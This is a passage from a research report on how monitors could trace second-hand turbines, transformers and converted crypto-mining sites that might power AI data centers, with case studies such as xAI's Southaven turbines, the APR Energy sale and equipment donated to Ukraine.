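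Data centers then became important customers. Utility Dive reported that APR planned to send four turbines, totaling more than 100 MW, to an unnamed American data center company. In January 2026, APR Energy (2026) announced that it had bought eight more turbines, which raised its fleet to over 1,100 MW. According to Latitude Media, APR's website also mentions supplying 375 MW to the largest AI training system in the United States. APR does not name the customer, but the description fits Colossus, the data center complex in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

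Elon Musk bought APR in May 2026 without announcing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews American mergers, revealed the buyer in a notice of 14 May that ended its review early. Duos Technologies, which owned 5 percent of APR's parent company, had disclosed the sale, but not the buyer, in a stock exchange filing. *FTC filing identifies Elon Musk as buyer of Jacksonville business* (Basch, 2026) connected the two documents.

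The sale closed on 26 May, and Duos received about $50.4 million (Chowdhry, 2026, *Duos Technologies Receives $50.4 Million From Sale Of New APR Energy Assets*). Another $9.9 million of its share went into escrow, where a third party holds it until certain obligations end. The first sum implies a total of about $1.0 billion for APR, and the two sums together imply $1.2 billion.

A separate SpaceX filing may describe the same purchase. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX agreed on 30 April to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment from an unnamed seller. SpaceX expected to complete that deal in May, and both deals were for assets, not shares. American merger notices list whoever ultimately controls the buyer, so Musk's name is consistent with a purchase by SpaceX. The price difference is harder to explain, though APR's parent may have repaid debts before dividing the proceeds.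 An analyst who treated the filings as describing two separate fleets could count more than 1,000 MW twice.

Trade statistics could not have shown this change of owner, but they could later include some of the units if Musk's companies import them.

xAI had also rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, estimate that about 400 MW of Solaris's 600 MW fleet was serving xAI by September 2025. xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of the company's orders, most of it to go to a joint venture that Solaris would own by a narrow majority. Solaris also rented some capacity from other firms to meet demand, so the company that installs a turbine may not be its owner. A monitor who asked each rental firm only for a list of its own machines could miss these units.

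### The power plant from overseas

In July 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that xAI was buying a power plant abroad and shipping it to the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms xAI is buying an overseas power plant* reported that Musk had confirmed this, and TweakTown's *Elon Musk says xAI is buying an overseas power plant* quoted his one-word confirmation, "accurate". w.media's *Musk’s xAI buys overseas power plant* (2025) quoted Patel's explanation that xAI could not get a new plant in the United States in time.

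Neither Patel nor Musk gave the plant's country, type or capacity. Tom's Hardware guessed that it was a combined-cycle gas plant, because the planned data center might need 1,400 to 1,960 MW and a nuclear plant would be almost impossible to move. A year later, its *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* still described the plant only as one that Musk was reportedly importing.

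xAI has since bought other large turbines abroad, but they are new. The South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility announced an order for two 380 MW turbines from an American technology company in October 2025 and an order for three more in December. Musk confirmed in January 2026 that xAI was the buyer, according to Tech Times' *Elon Musk's xAI Secures Massive Power Infrastructure* (2026). These five turbines total 1,900 MW. Nothing connects them with the plant from the previous summer, and Doosan announced the first order three months after Musk's confirmation. The earlier purchase may have fallen through, the plant may still be abroad, or Patel may have described some other arrangement loosely.

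Trade data are well suited to this question because a complete foreign plant would have to pass through an American port, and its heavy parts would fall under a few codes for turbines, generators and transformers. If xAI meant to connect the plant to the grid, it probably looked in countries that use 60 Hz, such as South Korea, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. But American import tables list goods by country of manufacture, so a search should not be limited to those four. An analyst could look for several large machines arriving at one port within a few months, then ask customs for the importer's name.

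At least for a plant of several hundred megawatts, the absence of such a cluster would suggest that the plant had not arrived, unless the Census Bureau had merged or withheld the figures.

### Southaven

xAI's best-documented turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant. They supply Colossus 2, a data center just across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a firm that tracks data center energy projects, estimates that Colossus 2 houses about 550,000 Nvidia chips. In May 2026 it had no grid supply, so the turbines' capacity was the best public guide to how much computing the site could run.

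xAI had already used temporary turbines at its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1. At least 16 were there by 12 June 2024, according to a congressional letter by Pallone (2026). In early 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent units, but the Southern Environmental Law Center found 35 turbines on flights over the site. Dozens of temporary turbines then left Colossus 1 around the time similar machines began to appear in Mississippi, according to a lawyer at the center quoted in Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Comparing serial numbers would show whether they were the same turbines.

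Mississippi's environmental regulator allowed portable turbines at Southaven to run without air permits for up to twelve months. Because of the exemption, no permit application listed every machine, and public counts fell far behind the actual number.

| Date | Temporary turbines for Colossus 2 | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Cleanview's timeline |
| January 2026 | 27 | xAI |
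| April 2026 | 33 | Groups suing xAI |
| May 2026 | 46 | State regulator |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| June 2026 | 60 | State regulator |
| July 2026 | 59, including two at another site | Reuters, from regulators' emails |
| July 2026 | 69 | State regulator |

By July, regulators had counted more than twice the 33 turbines that xAI had acknowledged in January. Much of the difference was real growth, since the company added 42 units in 2026. The January figure may therefore have been right at the time, but outsiders were still using it in April and May.

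From late 2025 to July, the number of turbines rose by a factor of 2.6 and their total capacity by a factor of 3.6. Cleanview gives 495 MW for the 27 turbines in late 2025, an average of 18 MW each, while Scientific American gives about 1,775 MW for the 69 in July, an average of 26 MW. An analyst who counted 69 turbines on an image and used the late-2025 average would have estimated about 1,265 MW, more than 500 MW too low. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the missed capacity could power nearly 400,000 H100s.

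Aerial images could show whether turbines were running as well as how many there were. For *A different set of rules*, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera in late January 2026. The images showed 15 unpermitted turbines running, nearly two weeks after the federal Environmental Protection Agency had restated that such turbines need permits. Public records obtained by Floodlight showed that 18 of the 27 had run at some time since November. The figures are compatible because the drone recorded one moment, when some units may have been on standby.

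Documents revealed turbines that photographs of Southaven would have missed. For *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, Reuters obtained emails between the state regulator and xAI's consultants through a public records request. The emails listed 57 turbines in Southaven and two more for the same project at a different site, which Reuters could not locate. The records also use the name of a subsidiary, MZX Tech, so a search for xAI alone could miss papers filed under that name. The NAACP, a civil rights organization that later sued xAI, names both companies and gives the plant's street address in its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026).

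An analyst would probably have learned very little about Southaven from trade data. Cleanview identifies the temporary turbines as Solar Titan 130s, GE TM2500s and other models. Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary, builds its machines mainly in California, and much of the rental fleet was already in the United States. Some units may have come back from jobs abroad, but their import records would list a rental company and a port, not a data center in Memphis. The site was also a poor test of whether anyone could find a hidden cluster, because its owner was famous, its neighbors could hear the turbines, and the reporters who flew a drone there already knew the location.

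SpaceXAI agreed with the regulator on 30 July 2026 to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*. It had shut down 11 by the end of August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). That autumn a federal judge found that the state had misread federal law when it exempted the turbines. The regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and that the ruling did not bind it, Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* reported.

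The turbines' departure from Southaven will release about 1,775 MW of second-hand capacity within a year, enough for more than thirteen 130 MW clusters. SpaceXAI may use the turbines at other sites, return them to rental firms or sell them. A monitor would want to record each unit's serial number, owner and next destination before it leaves, since the turbines will be much harder to find once dispersed.

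A permanent plant of 41 turbines and about 1,240 MW will replace the temporary turbines. Eight of the 41 are PE6000s, converted aircraft engines that will provide roughly a third of the plant's capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reported their installation in November 2026. The same month, the state's permit board upheld the plant's permit after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The permanent turbines are easier to trace than the temporary ones because the permit lists their models and number.

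### Relocations outside the AI industry

Other industries have moved power equipment between countries for decades, mostly in emergencies. These cross-border moves are a better test of trade data than Southaven.

After Russian attacks destroyed much of Ukraine's generating capacity, Lithuania gave Ukraine the equipment from Vilnius-3, a retired heat and power plant of about 360 MW. According to the European Commission, which coordinated the transfer, 149 shipments carried nearly 2,400 tonnes of equipment over eleven months. The heaviest pieces weighed about 170 tonnes.

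Although Lithuania gave the plant to Ukraine, Lithuania should have recorded exports, and Ukraine imports, over most of a year. An analyst who searched only for gas turbines would have found none, because the plant burned gas in boilers to drive steam turbines. Weight is also more useful than declared value as a guide to capacity, because the plant was not sold and so had no sale price. The shipments total about 6.7 tonnes for each MW of the plant's former capacity, far more per MW than a trailer-mounted turbine, and would be difficult for both countries' customs offices to overlook.

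Thailand's state electricity company lent two gas turbines to Tokyo Electric Power after the earthquake and nuclear accident of March 2011. The units came from the Nong Chok power plant and had a capacity of 122 MW each. Thailand and eastern Japan both use 50 Hz, so the engineers did not have to change the frequency. (Western Japan uses 60 Hz, and the turbines would have been much less useful there.)

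The loan resembles an operating lease, which both countries should leave out of their trade data, but a statistical office that applied the one-year test might include it. However, the two companies announced the transfer, and their asset records should show where the machines were. APR Energy also sent 203 MW to Japan that year on its usual rental terms, so Japan's emergency capacity included at least 447 MW of foreign equipment that import figures might have left out.

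In a more recent rental, APR Energy agreed in April 2025 to supply Mexico's national utility with six mobile turbines, totaling 150 MW, for the summer peak in Baja California, and aimed to have them running within 90 days (APR Energy, 2025). If the turbines came from outside Mexico, this was probably another operating lease that trade statistics should omit, but the utility would know how much capacity it had rented.

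Siemens's Russian joint venture sold four new SGT5-2000E turbines for a power plant in Taman, in southern Russia. European sanctions prohibited supplying such equipment to Crimea, which Russia had annexed from Ukraine in 2014. In July 2017, Reuters reported that turbines had reached the peninsula, and Siemens confirmed later that month that all four had gone there against its wishes. Although the turbines had been sold new, the buyer, the Russian state-owned company Technopromexport, said that it had bought turbines on the secondary market and that Russian firms had modernized them.

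The gas turbines sent to Crimea had been resold but had not previously been in service. Siemens sued two companies with nearly the same name, one of which had resold the turbines to the other. A resale can put new equipment on the secondary market in a legal sense without adding any running hours. The two Crimean power stations that received the turbines have a combined capacity of about 940 MW, including their steam turbines.

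Trade statistics were almost useless for detecting this diversion. Russia treats Crimea as its own territory, so it records no export when goods move there, and Ukraine could not collect customs data on a peninsula it did not control. A monitor relying on Russian customs records would have found at most some imported components for the joint venture's factory. Physical sightings and Siemens's knowledge of its own machines revealed the move. An operating log with no running hours would also have contradicted the buyer's account, so monitors who are told that equipment is second-hand should ask for its operating log and the manufacturer's serial record.

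### The cases compared

| Case | Capacity and equipment | Timing | What revealed it | Could trade data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's order | 650 MW; 13 converted aircraft engines | Delivery by summer 2027 | ProEnergy's announcement | At most, imports of old engines |
| xAI's overseas plant | Unknown | Confirmed July 2025; no public report of arrival | Patel's statement and Musk's reply | Yes, if a large plant enters the country |
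| Purchase of APR Energy | More than 1,100 MW; mobile turbines | Closed 26 May 2026 | FTC notice and Duos's filing | No, only later movements across borders |
| Southaven | About 1,775 MW; 69 temporary turbines | Summer 2025 to July 2026 | Images, state counts and emails | Very little; most moves were probably domestic |
| Lithuania to Ukraine | About 360 MW; nearly 2,400 tonnes of steam plant equipment | Eleven months of shipments | European Commission's announcement | Yes, under steam turbines, generators and related codes |
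| Thailand to Japan | 244 MW; two gas turbines | 2011 | The two utilities' announcements | Depends on how customs treated the loan |
| APR Energy to Baja California | 150 MW; six mobile turbines | 90-day target in 2025 | APR's announcement | No, if it was an operating lease |
| Taman to Crimea | About 940 MW in the completed plants; four new gas turbines | Reached Crimea by July 2017 | Reporters and the manufacturer | No, because Russia counted the move as domestic |

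## Tracing refurbished and reused transformers

A cluster's transformers may be second-hand too. As a group, used transformers are harder to trace than used turbines because there are far more of them, but a single large one is often easy to recognize from its nameplate. Manufacturers build only about 1.3 large transformers per design, according to an industry source cited in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014). The maker, rating and voltages may therefore narrow a search to one or two machines. Custom design also limits where an old transformer can be used.

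### What an old transformer has to match

The rating in MVA has to cover the load, but it is a poor guide by itself. The dealer TDI Group lists a 93 MVA transformer that could on paper supply about 84 MW. But it is for an electric arc furnace, which melts scrap steel, so it takes in 46,000 volts and delivers only 780. On a three-phase supply, the usual kind for large loads, the current depends on the rating and the voltage:

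current = rating ÷ (√3 × voltage)

At 780 volts, 93 MVA is about 69,000 amperes, far more than a data center's switchgear can carry, so the buyer has to check the voltages on both sides of the transformer.

A used European transformer, built for 50 Hz, would adapt to the American frequency of 60 Hz more easily than the reverse, though its voltages may not fit. The magnetic flux in a transformer's core rises with the voltage and falls with the frequency. At its rated voltage, a 60 Hz transformer on a 50 Hz grid would carry 20 percent more flux than it was designed for. That could overheat the core, so the owner would have to reduce the voltage by about a sixth. A 50 Hz transformer, however, can usually run on a 60 Hz grid at its full voltage.

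A transformer's percentage impedance measures how strongly it limits current. The largest short-circuit current is roughly the rated current divided by the impedance, so a transformer with 8 percent impedance could pass 12.5 times its rated current into a fault. The buyer's circuit breakers must be able to interrupt that current. If two transformers run in parallel, the one with the lower impedance carries more than its share of the load.

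A transformer's rating can change with its cooling. The same unit may handle 60 MVA with no fans, 80 MVA with fans, and 100 MVA with fans and oil pumps. It could therefore appear in two records under different ratings, and a buyer who receives it without working pumps can't use the 100 MVA rating.

The paper insulation around the windings usually determines how long an old transformer will last. Heat makes the paper brittle, and replacing it requires rewinding the transformer. International loading guides assume that ordinary paper ages twice as fast for every 6 °C rise in temperature. This matters for data centers, which run at a high load day and night. Some utilities have reported that their distribution transformers most commonly peak at 45 to 55 percent of their rating, according to *Distribution Transformer Demand*, a fact sheet from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. A transformer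 that would have lasted another twenty years in a suburb might wear out much sooner beside a cluster of data centers.

Finally, the transformer has to reach the site and fit there. Large transformers weigh about 100 to 400 US tons. Before moving one, crews drain the oil and remove the radiators and bushings (the insulated terminals on top). Oil makes up a quarter of the furnace transformer's weight. The buyer's checklist in *How AI Growth is Transforming Power Equipment Demand in Data Centers* (2024), a vendor's guide, also includes physical dimensions, because a replacement may have to fit in the old transformer's space.

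### Refurbishment and its records

Refurbishment normally begins with an oil sample. A laboratory measures its moisture, acidity and dissolved gases. Overheating and electrical arcing produce different gases, so the mix helps identify the fault. The laboratory can also estimate the insulation's age from furans, chemicals that decaying paper releases. Technicians then measure the voltage ratio, the resistance of the windings and the condition of the insulation.

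If the results are good, the workshop may only need to clean the oil and replace gaskets, gauges and worn bushings. It must dry damp windings, usually with heat and a vacuum. If a winding has failed, the workshop can put new copper and paper on the old core. It then repeats the electrical tests and checks the impedance. Maddox, an American firm that remanufactures transformers, also sands and paints each transformer to look new, so an inspector can't judge its age by appearance.

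| Step | Record | How it identifies the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Oil tests | Laboratory reports, often going back years | Usually by serial number and owner |
| Electrical tests | Test sheets with ratio, resistance and impedance | By serial number; the readings can also be compared with the factory's |
| Drying and oil treatment | Workshop log; papers for the old oil | Through the job number |
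| New high-voltage bushings | Bushing maker's order file | Makers usually customize them for one transformer |
| Rewinding | Winding design, copper order, new rating plate | By the original serial number, if the workshop keeps it |
| Final test | Certificate for the buyer | By serial number, old or new |

A workshop normally leaves the original nameplate in place after a repair. If a rewind changes the rating or voltages, the workshop should add or substitute a plate with the new figures, and good practice is to repeat the old serial number. But a remanufacturer may assign its own number, so a monitor should ask for both numbers and for the test results from before and after the work. If the nameplate is missing, the core's dimensions and the original factory test report could still identify a large transformer.

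### A 600 MVA transformer from a closed coal plant

Transformers work in either direction, so a three-phase generator step-up transformer that raised a coal plant's output from 22,000 volts to 345,000 could be reused to take power from a 345,000-volt line and deliver it at 22,000 volts. If it were rated at 600 MVA, it could supply 540 MW at a power factor of 0.9, enough for about 415,000 H100s. That rating is large but not exceptional. Prolec GE's *Generation Step-Up Transformers* (2024) lists three-phase models up to 1,000 MVA.

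The main obstacle is the low-voltage side, which would carry about 15,700 amperes at full load. In the coal plant, that current came from a single generator through a short run of heavy metal conductors. A data center has to divide it among many circuits, and ordinary switchgear at this voltage carries at most about 4,000 amperes per section. A short circuit would be worse because, with a typical impedance of 12 percent, up to 131,000 amperes could flow, roughly twice what the strongest common switchgear can interrupt.

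The voltage is also inconvenient, since American data centers more often distribute power at 13,800 or 34,500 volts. The low-voltage winding usually has no neutral point, so the buyer would need a separate grounding transformer to detect faults safely. Most step-up transformers can't adjust their voltage while running, because the generator's controls regulated it.

If the buyer keeps the old windings, it needs special high-current switchgear, reactors to limit short circuits, and more transformers. It could order either intermediate transformers that convert 22,000 volts to a standard voltage or about 200 small transformers of 3 MVA each with unusual 22,000-volt inputs. Either order would be a clue to the project, even if the big transformer left no trade record.

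The other option is to rewind the low-voltage side for 34,500 volts. That would reduce the current to about 10,000 amperes, which the workshop could divide between two or more windings. But the new winding would need 57 percent more turns and thicker insulation in the same space, so the transformer might lose part of its rating. Few workshops have the very large cranes, drying ovens and test equipment needed for this work, so a monitor can realistically ask each one about its recent jobs.

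A buyer would also be relying on one transformer for 540 MW, while data center operators usually prefer several smaller ones so that one failure doesn't stop the whole site. The old step-up transformer would be much more useful at a new power plant with a large generator of about the same voltage. Importing such a transformer is therefore better evidence of a power plant than of a cluster on the grid.

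Some old coal plants might become data centers with their electrical equipment still in place. PNNL, an American national laboratory, points out that retired plants often keep electrical infrastructure that new users could take over. The energy research firm Enverus estimates that at least 70 gigawatts of retired American coal capacity could be converted to cleaner power sources, according to Fortune (2025). That equals the capacity of about 130 transformers like this one, though many owners may already have scrapped theirs. A cluster at such a site could use the existing switchyard and grid connection with new step-down transformers. The grid operator's connection file would be a better place to look for it than trade data.

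### Substation and distribution transformers

Substation transformers are much easier to reuse. One that lowers 138,000 volts to 34,500 or 13,800 already produces a voltage that a data center can distribute, and many can adjust their output voltage under load. Two 75 MVA transformers would carry the 145 MVA that a 130 MW cluster needs, and a third would serve as a spare. Utilities release them when they upgrade substations, and closed crypto-mining sites are another source.

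Distribution transformers are smaller still, from 10 to 5,000 kilovolt-amperes (5 MVA). NREL estimates that the United States has 60 to 80 million of them in service and adds or replaces 1.5 to 2.4 million a year. Most are too small for a data center. But the largest common type, the three-phase ground-mounted transformer of 1 to 5 MVA, makes up 1.1 percent of the total, or at least 660,000 units. A 130 MW cluster would need only about 58 of them at 2.5 MVA each. Most distribution transformers sold in the United States are made there, and the rest come from Canada and Mexico, so a buyer of used ones would seldom need to import any.

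An analyst who does find a cluster's transformers should not add up their ratings, because the same power passes through each stage of transformers. NREL counts two step-down stages in a data center, one for the site and one nearer the servers, and a large site also has a substation stage. The 130 MW cluster could therefore have 145 MVA at each of three stages, or 435 MVA in total, before any spares. Treating that total as the load would overstate the cluster's size by a factor of three.

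### Delivery times and the refurbishers' market

New transformers are slow to arrive. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) puts average US delivery times in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for step-up transformers (144 in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*). The average was around 50 weeks in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*. In May 2026, Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* reported waits of up to four years for some high-capacity models.

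Forecasts of the American transformer shortage in 2030 differ. In Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske's *Mind the gap*, Wood Mackenzie analysts expect the shortage of step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 in 2025 to 140 in 2030, as factories expand and support for renewable energy declines. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) gives a more pessimistic forecast. Because there is little public data on manufacturing capacity, it estimates capacity from the supply of copper, steel and other materials. Under high demand growth, its model projects that the United States will be nearly 15 percent short of transformers by 2030, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*.

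Patrick Tarver, a broker at Bolt Electrical, disputes that there is a shortage. He told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings, and he blamed utilities' purchasing rules, which keep out lesser-known suppliers. He has an interest in saying so, but an evader not bound by a utility's approved-vendor list might well get a new transformer in less than the average lead time.

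Maddox says in *Beating the Transformer Bottleneck*, an article it sponsored in Power Magazine, that it can ship remanufactured distribution transformers in one to four weeks, compared with 60 to 80 weeks for new ones from a factory, and that buyers save 10 to 40 percent. It buys old transformers from utilities, demolition contractors and recyclers, sometimes for five times their scrap value, and rebuilds them at five American workshops. These figures come from a seller and apply to small transformers. A large one that needs a rewind would take far longer.

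No published source seems to measure what share of transformer demand refurbished equipment meets. Reuters reports only that some developers refurbish old transformers to use until new ones arrive. Yao and Dvorkin divide demand into new deployment and replacement, and expect replacement to account for a growing share of transformer additions by 2030. Each replacement frees an old transformer that somebody might refurbish, so the supply will probably grow. To measure that supply, a monitor would need workshops' sales figures and utilities' lists of the transformers they have sold or scrapped.

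### Contaminated oil and waste notices

Some old transformers contain PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls), toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in insulating fluids because they resist fire. The United States banned the manufacture of PCBs in 1979. Its rules generally require owners to assume that an untested oil-filled transformer made before July of that year contains between 50 and 500 parts per million of PCBs. Refilling a transformer with clean oil may not remove all the PCBs at once, because the paper and wood inside absorbed some and release them slowly.

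Two treaties restrict trade in contaminated equipment. The Stockholm Convention, on long-lasting pollutants, allows member countries to export or import equipment containing PCBs only for environmentally sound waste management. The Basel Convention, on hazardous waste, requires written consent from the importing country and any transit countries before a shipment leaves. It covers waste equipment with PCBs at 50 milligrams per kilogram or more and, since January 2025, electrical waste that isn't hazardous.

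A Basel notice would give a monitor details that published trade tables lack, including the exporter, the receiving plant, the route and the planned dates. Another document travels with each load, and the receiving plant has to confirm receipt of the waste and, later, its disposal. If the plant never confirms disposal, the transformer may have gone back into service, and the plant should be able to say where it is.

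These records leave out most reuse. A transformer with clean oil and good test results normally counts as a product when sold for further use, so it needs no waste notice. A broken one that the buyer intends to repair is harder to classify, and the exporting and importing countries may disagree. The European Union's special rules for electronic waste cover only equipment designed for up to 1,000 volts of alternating current, but its general rules on waste shipments still apply above that limit. The United States has not ratified either treaty and relies on its own laws and separate agreements.

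### Lithuanian and Latvian transformers in Ukraine

The Japan Times (2022) reported that in December 2022 Lithuania was preparing to send Ukraine a disused transformer from 1980, by sea to Romania and then overland. The following month, Lithuania's Ministry of Transport and Communications made a request to the European Union, probably for the same transformer, that shows how much a transport file can contain.

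The file describes the dismantled parts of an autotransformer, a transformer whose high- and low-voltage circuits share part of a winding. The transformer's designation, ATDCTN-200000/330/110, gives its rating (200 MVA) and main voltages (330 and 110 kilovolts). The file also gives the pickup address in Šiauliai, the date the parts would be ready, the contractor, and contacts at both ends. It lists a regional power company as the final recipient, but the delivery address is a substation near Lviv, outside that company's region. A monitor who checked only the recipient's own sites could have missed the transformer.

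The 97 tons of insulating oil are listed separately, with their own customs code and a note that they are not dangerous cargo. A large purchase of such oil could therefore help confirm that a transformer is being installed, even one from within the country. Import data arranged by country of manufacture could also be misleading. The 1980 transformer was built in what is now Ukraine, so the data might show Ukraine importing from itself.

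The Lithuanian transformer reached Ukraine in March 2023. According to Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's *Ukraine received a powerful autotransformer from Lithuania*, the move was the largest logistics operation the EU's disaster-response system had ever coordinated. Lithuania.lt reported that a second transformer of the same rating weighed almost 200 tons when ready for transport, and that a new equivalent would have cost more than €2.5 million and taken about two years to make. By October 2025, the Lithuanian grid operator had delivered its fourth transformer (Litgrid, 2025).

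These transfers were possible because Lithuania and Ukraine use the same transmission voltages, which many other European countries do not. Lithuania also had serviceable equipment to spare, which its grid operator was dismantling as it upgraded substations to connect with the rest of Europe, UNN reported. Such upgrades are public and take years, so a monitor could ask the operator in advance which transformers it will no longer need.

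Latvia's power company donated a 250 MVA transformer and 60 tonnes of oil in a shipment of more than 325 tonnes, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives more than 325 t of power equipment from Latvian donor*. By then, donors had sent Ukraine 1,110 shipments of power equipment totaling about 15,300 tonnes, an average of 14 tonnes. The Latvian shipment weighed more than 20 times the average, so it would have stood out in any list sorted by weight.

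## Checking closed and converted crypto-mining sites

The 137 American crypto mines in the federal count average 75 MW each, enough to power about 58,000 H100s. When one of them closes, an analyst needs to find out what happened to its grid connection and its transformers.

### What a mine contains

Electricity normally reaches a large mine over a high-voltage line. A substation reduces the voltage to a medium level, often 34,500 volts in the United States, and switchgear divides the power among several cables. Rows of smaller transformers then reduce the voltage to a few hundred volts for the computers. A 100 MW mine would need about 45 of these transformers at 2.5 MVA each, plus one or more large ones in the substation.

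Crypto-mining buildings are simple. Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023) describes a 150 MW mine in Ekibastuz with eight halls, each 60 meters long, where fans blow hot air out past two-story racks. A smaller mine nearby ran 10,500 machines on 35 MW, or about 3.3 kW each. Other miners keep their machines in shipping containers, which may cross a border under a customs code unrelated to power equipment.

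Some crypto mines generate their own electricity with gas-fired piston generators, often beside oil wells that have no pipeline for their gas. Crusoe, the AI data center builder, started out this way. These mines have no grid connection to check, and a truck can take the generators away.

A closed mine's owner may convert the site to AI, sell the equipment piece by piece, or move the whole installation abroad.

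### Conversion to AI

Many listed mining companies are choosing to convert their sites. S&P Global analyst Ansari (2026) names IREN, Riot, Core Scientific, HIVE, Cipher and TeraWulf among those shifting capacity to AI and similar computing.

Core Scientific publishes unusually detailed figures. By mid-July 2026, it was billing AI customers for 437 MW, enough for about 336,000 H100s, and had leased out about 1,100 MW in total (Core Scientific, 2026). An analyst who used the leased figure would overstate the capacity in use by a factor of 2.5. When the company published its results for the last quarter of 2025, it had about 350 MW live for the AI cloud company CoreWeave and expected to deliver about 590 MW by early 2027.

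The company's electricity costs also reflect the conversion. In the second quarter of 2025, AI customers accounted for about 9 percent of the $37 million it spent on power for mining and AI. A year later, they accounted for 63 percent of $55 million.

At other companies, the clearest sign of conversion is idle mining machines. TeraWulf owned about 54,100 machines at the end of March 2026 but was running about 35,500, according to TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026). At 3.3 kilowatts each, the idle machines would have used about 62 MW, some of which may now be available for AI. Cipher shut down mining at its Black Pearl site and put $30.8 million of machines up for sale. Bitcoinist's *Keel Infrastructure Shuts US Bitcoin Mining Sites In Shift Toward AI* reported that Keel, formerly Bitfarms, has closed all its American mines to reuse the sites for AI but still mines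 in Canada.

The owner of a converted site may not own the AI chips in it. Protos' *Can the pivot to AI save crypto miners?* reports that Core Scientific houses its customers' hardware, while IREN leases chips to Microsoft. A monitor should ask both the site's owner and its customers what is installed.

Conversion requires a good deal of new equipment. A miner can switch off for an hour when electricity is expensive and lose only an hour's income, but AI customers expect an almost constant supply. Their chips also produce far more heat in a given space than air-cooled mining sheds can remove. ABC Money's *The Great Compute Pivot* (2026) lists liquid cooling and reliable power among the main things that mines lack. In 2025, Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025) quoted an analyst who thought that companies like Google and Amazon might doubt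 miners' ability to convert their simpler buildings. (The acquisition later fell through.)

According to ABC Money's *Bitcoin Mining Was Supposed to Be Dead, Then AI Compute Changed Everything* (2026), a mine converted to AI computing keeps its substations, transformer capacity, permits and power contracts, while the mining machines are removed and electricians install heavier cabling. ABC Money gives little sourcing, but Core Scientific's accounts also suggest that much of a mine is lost in conversion. In the first quarter of 2026, the company wrote off $151.6 million of mining equipment and $114.9 million of mining infrastructure. It also had to correct earlier accounts that overstated the value of assets it had committed to demolish during conversion. These totals do not separate transformers from sheds and fans, so they don't show how much electrical equipment survived.

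The new cooling units and backup generators may be imported, which would give a monitor a recent trade record to look for. The transformers already on the site are harder to trace. If a mining company imported them in 2021 and an AI company took over the site in 2026, the only trade record would be five years old and in the mining company's name, because trade statistics leave out equipment sold in place. An analyst who compares this year's imports with this year's data centers would miss the site, so it makes more sense to start from a list of crypto-mining sites and treat each one as power capacity the country already has.

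Tax files may help to build that list. In Kazakhstan, about 100 mining-related companies joined Astana Hub, a state technology park whose members could import transformers, cabling and mining machines duty-free. The government later expelled them and told some to pay the tax on those imports. Officials would have needed to know what each company had imported to calculate the tax, so their files may describe the equipment far better than published trade tables do.

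### Bankruptcies and auctions

Bankruptcy court records are a good source on equipment that leaves a mine, because a bankrupt company normally needs the court's approval to sell major assets. Compute North (2022), which hosted other companies' mining machines, asked a Texas court to approve sale procedures for its equipment containers, power transformers and spare parts.

In Core Scientific's own earlier bankruptcy, the judge let the company transfer more than $20 million of electrical equipment to Priority Power Management, a firm that negotiated its energy contracts. The dispute concerned two sites in west Texas that were supposed to add 1,000 MW, according to ABI's *Core Scientific Bankruptcy Judge Approves Transfer of Over $20M of Equipment*. A search limited to working mines could miss equipment like this, bought for a site that is not yet finished.

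In October 2024, TheEnergyMag's *Another Distressed Bitcoin Mine Set for Auction* (2024) reported that a court had allowed the mining company Rhodium to sell all or part of its assets. HGP's *Rhodium* (2025) lists more than 20 Eaton transformers, cooling towers, forklifts and hundreds of valves for an August 2025 auction in two Texas towns, but it doesn't give the transformers' ratings. Twenty transformers rated at 2.5 MVA could supply about 45 MW, while small ones for lighting and office sockets would be irrelevant. The nameplates would show the ratings, and a monitor who followed the case would have had ten months to photograph them before the auction.

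Many sales involve only mining computers. The bankrupt crypto lender Celsius sold 2,687 unused machines for $1.3 million, or about $480 each, with the buyer paying for shipping, according to The Block's *Celsius sells bitcoin mining machines for $1.3 million* (2023). The machines Cipher has put up for sale are also computers. Bitcoin machines have chips that can do only one kind of calculation, so they are useless for AI. Their sale may mean that a site has spare power, but it isn't evidence of what happened to the transformers.

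### China's ban in 2021

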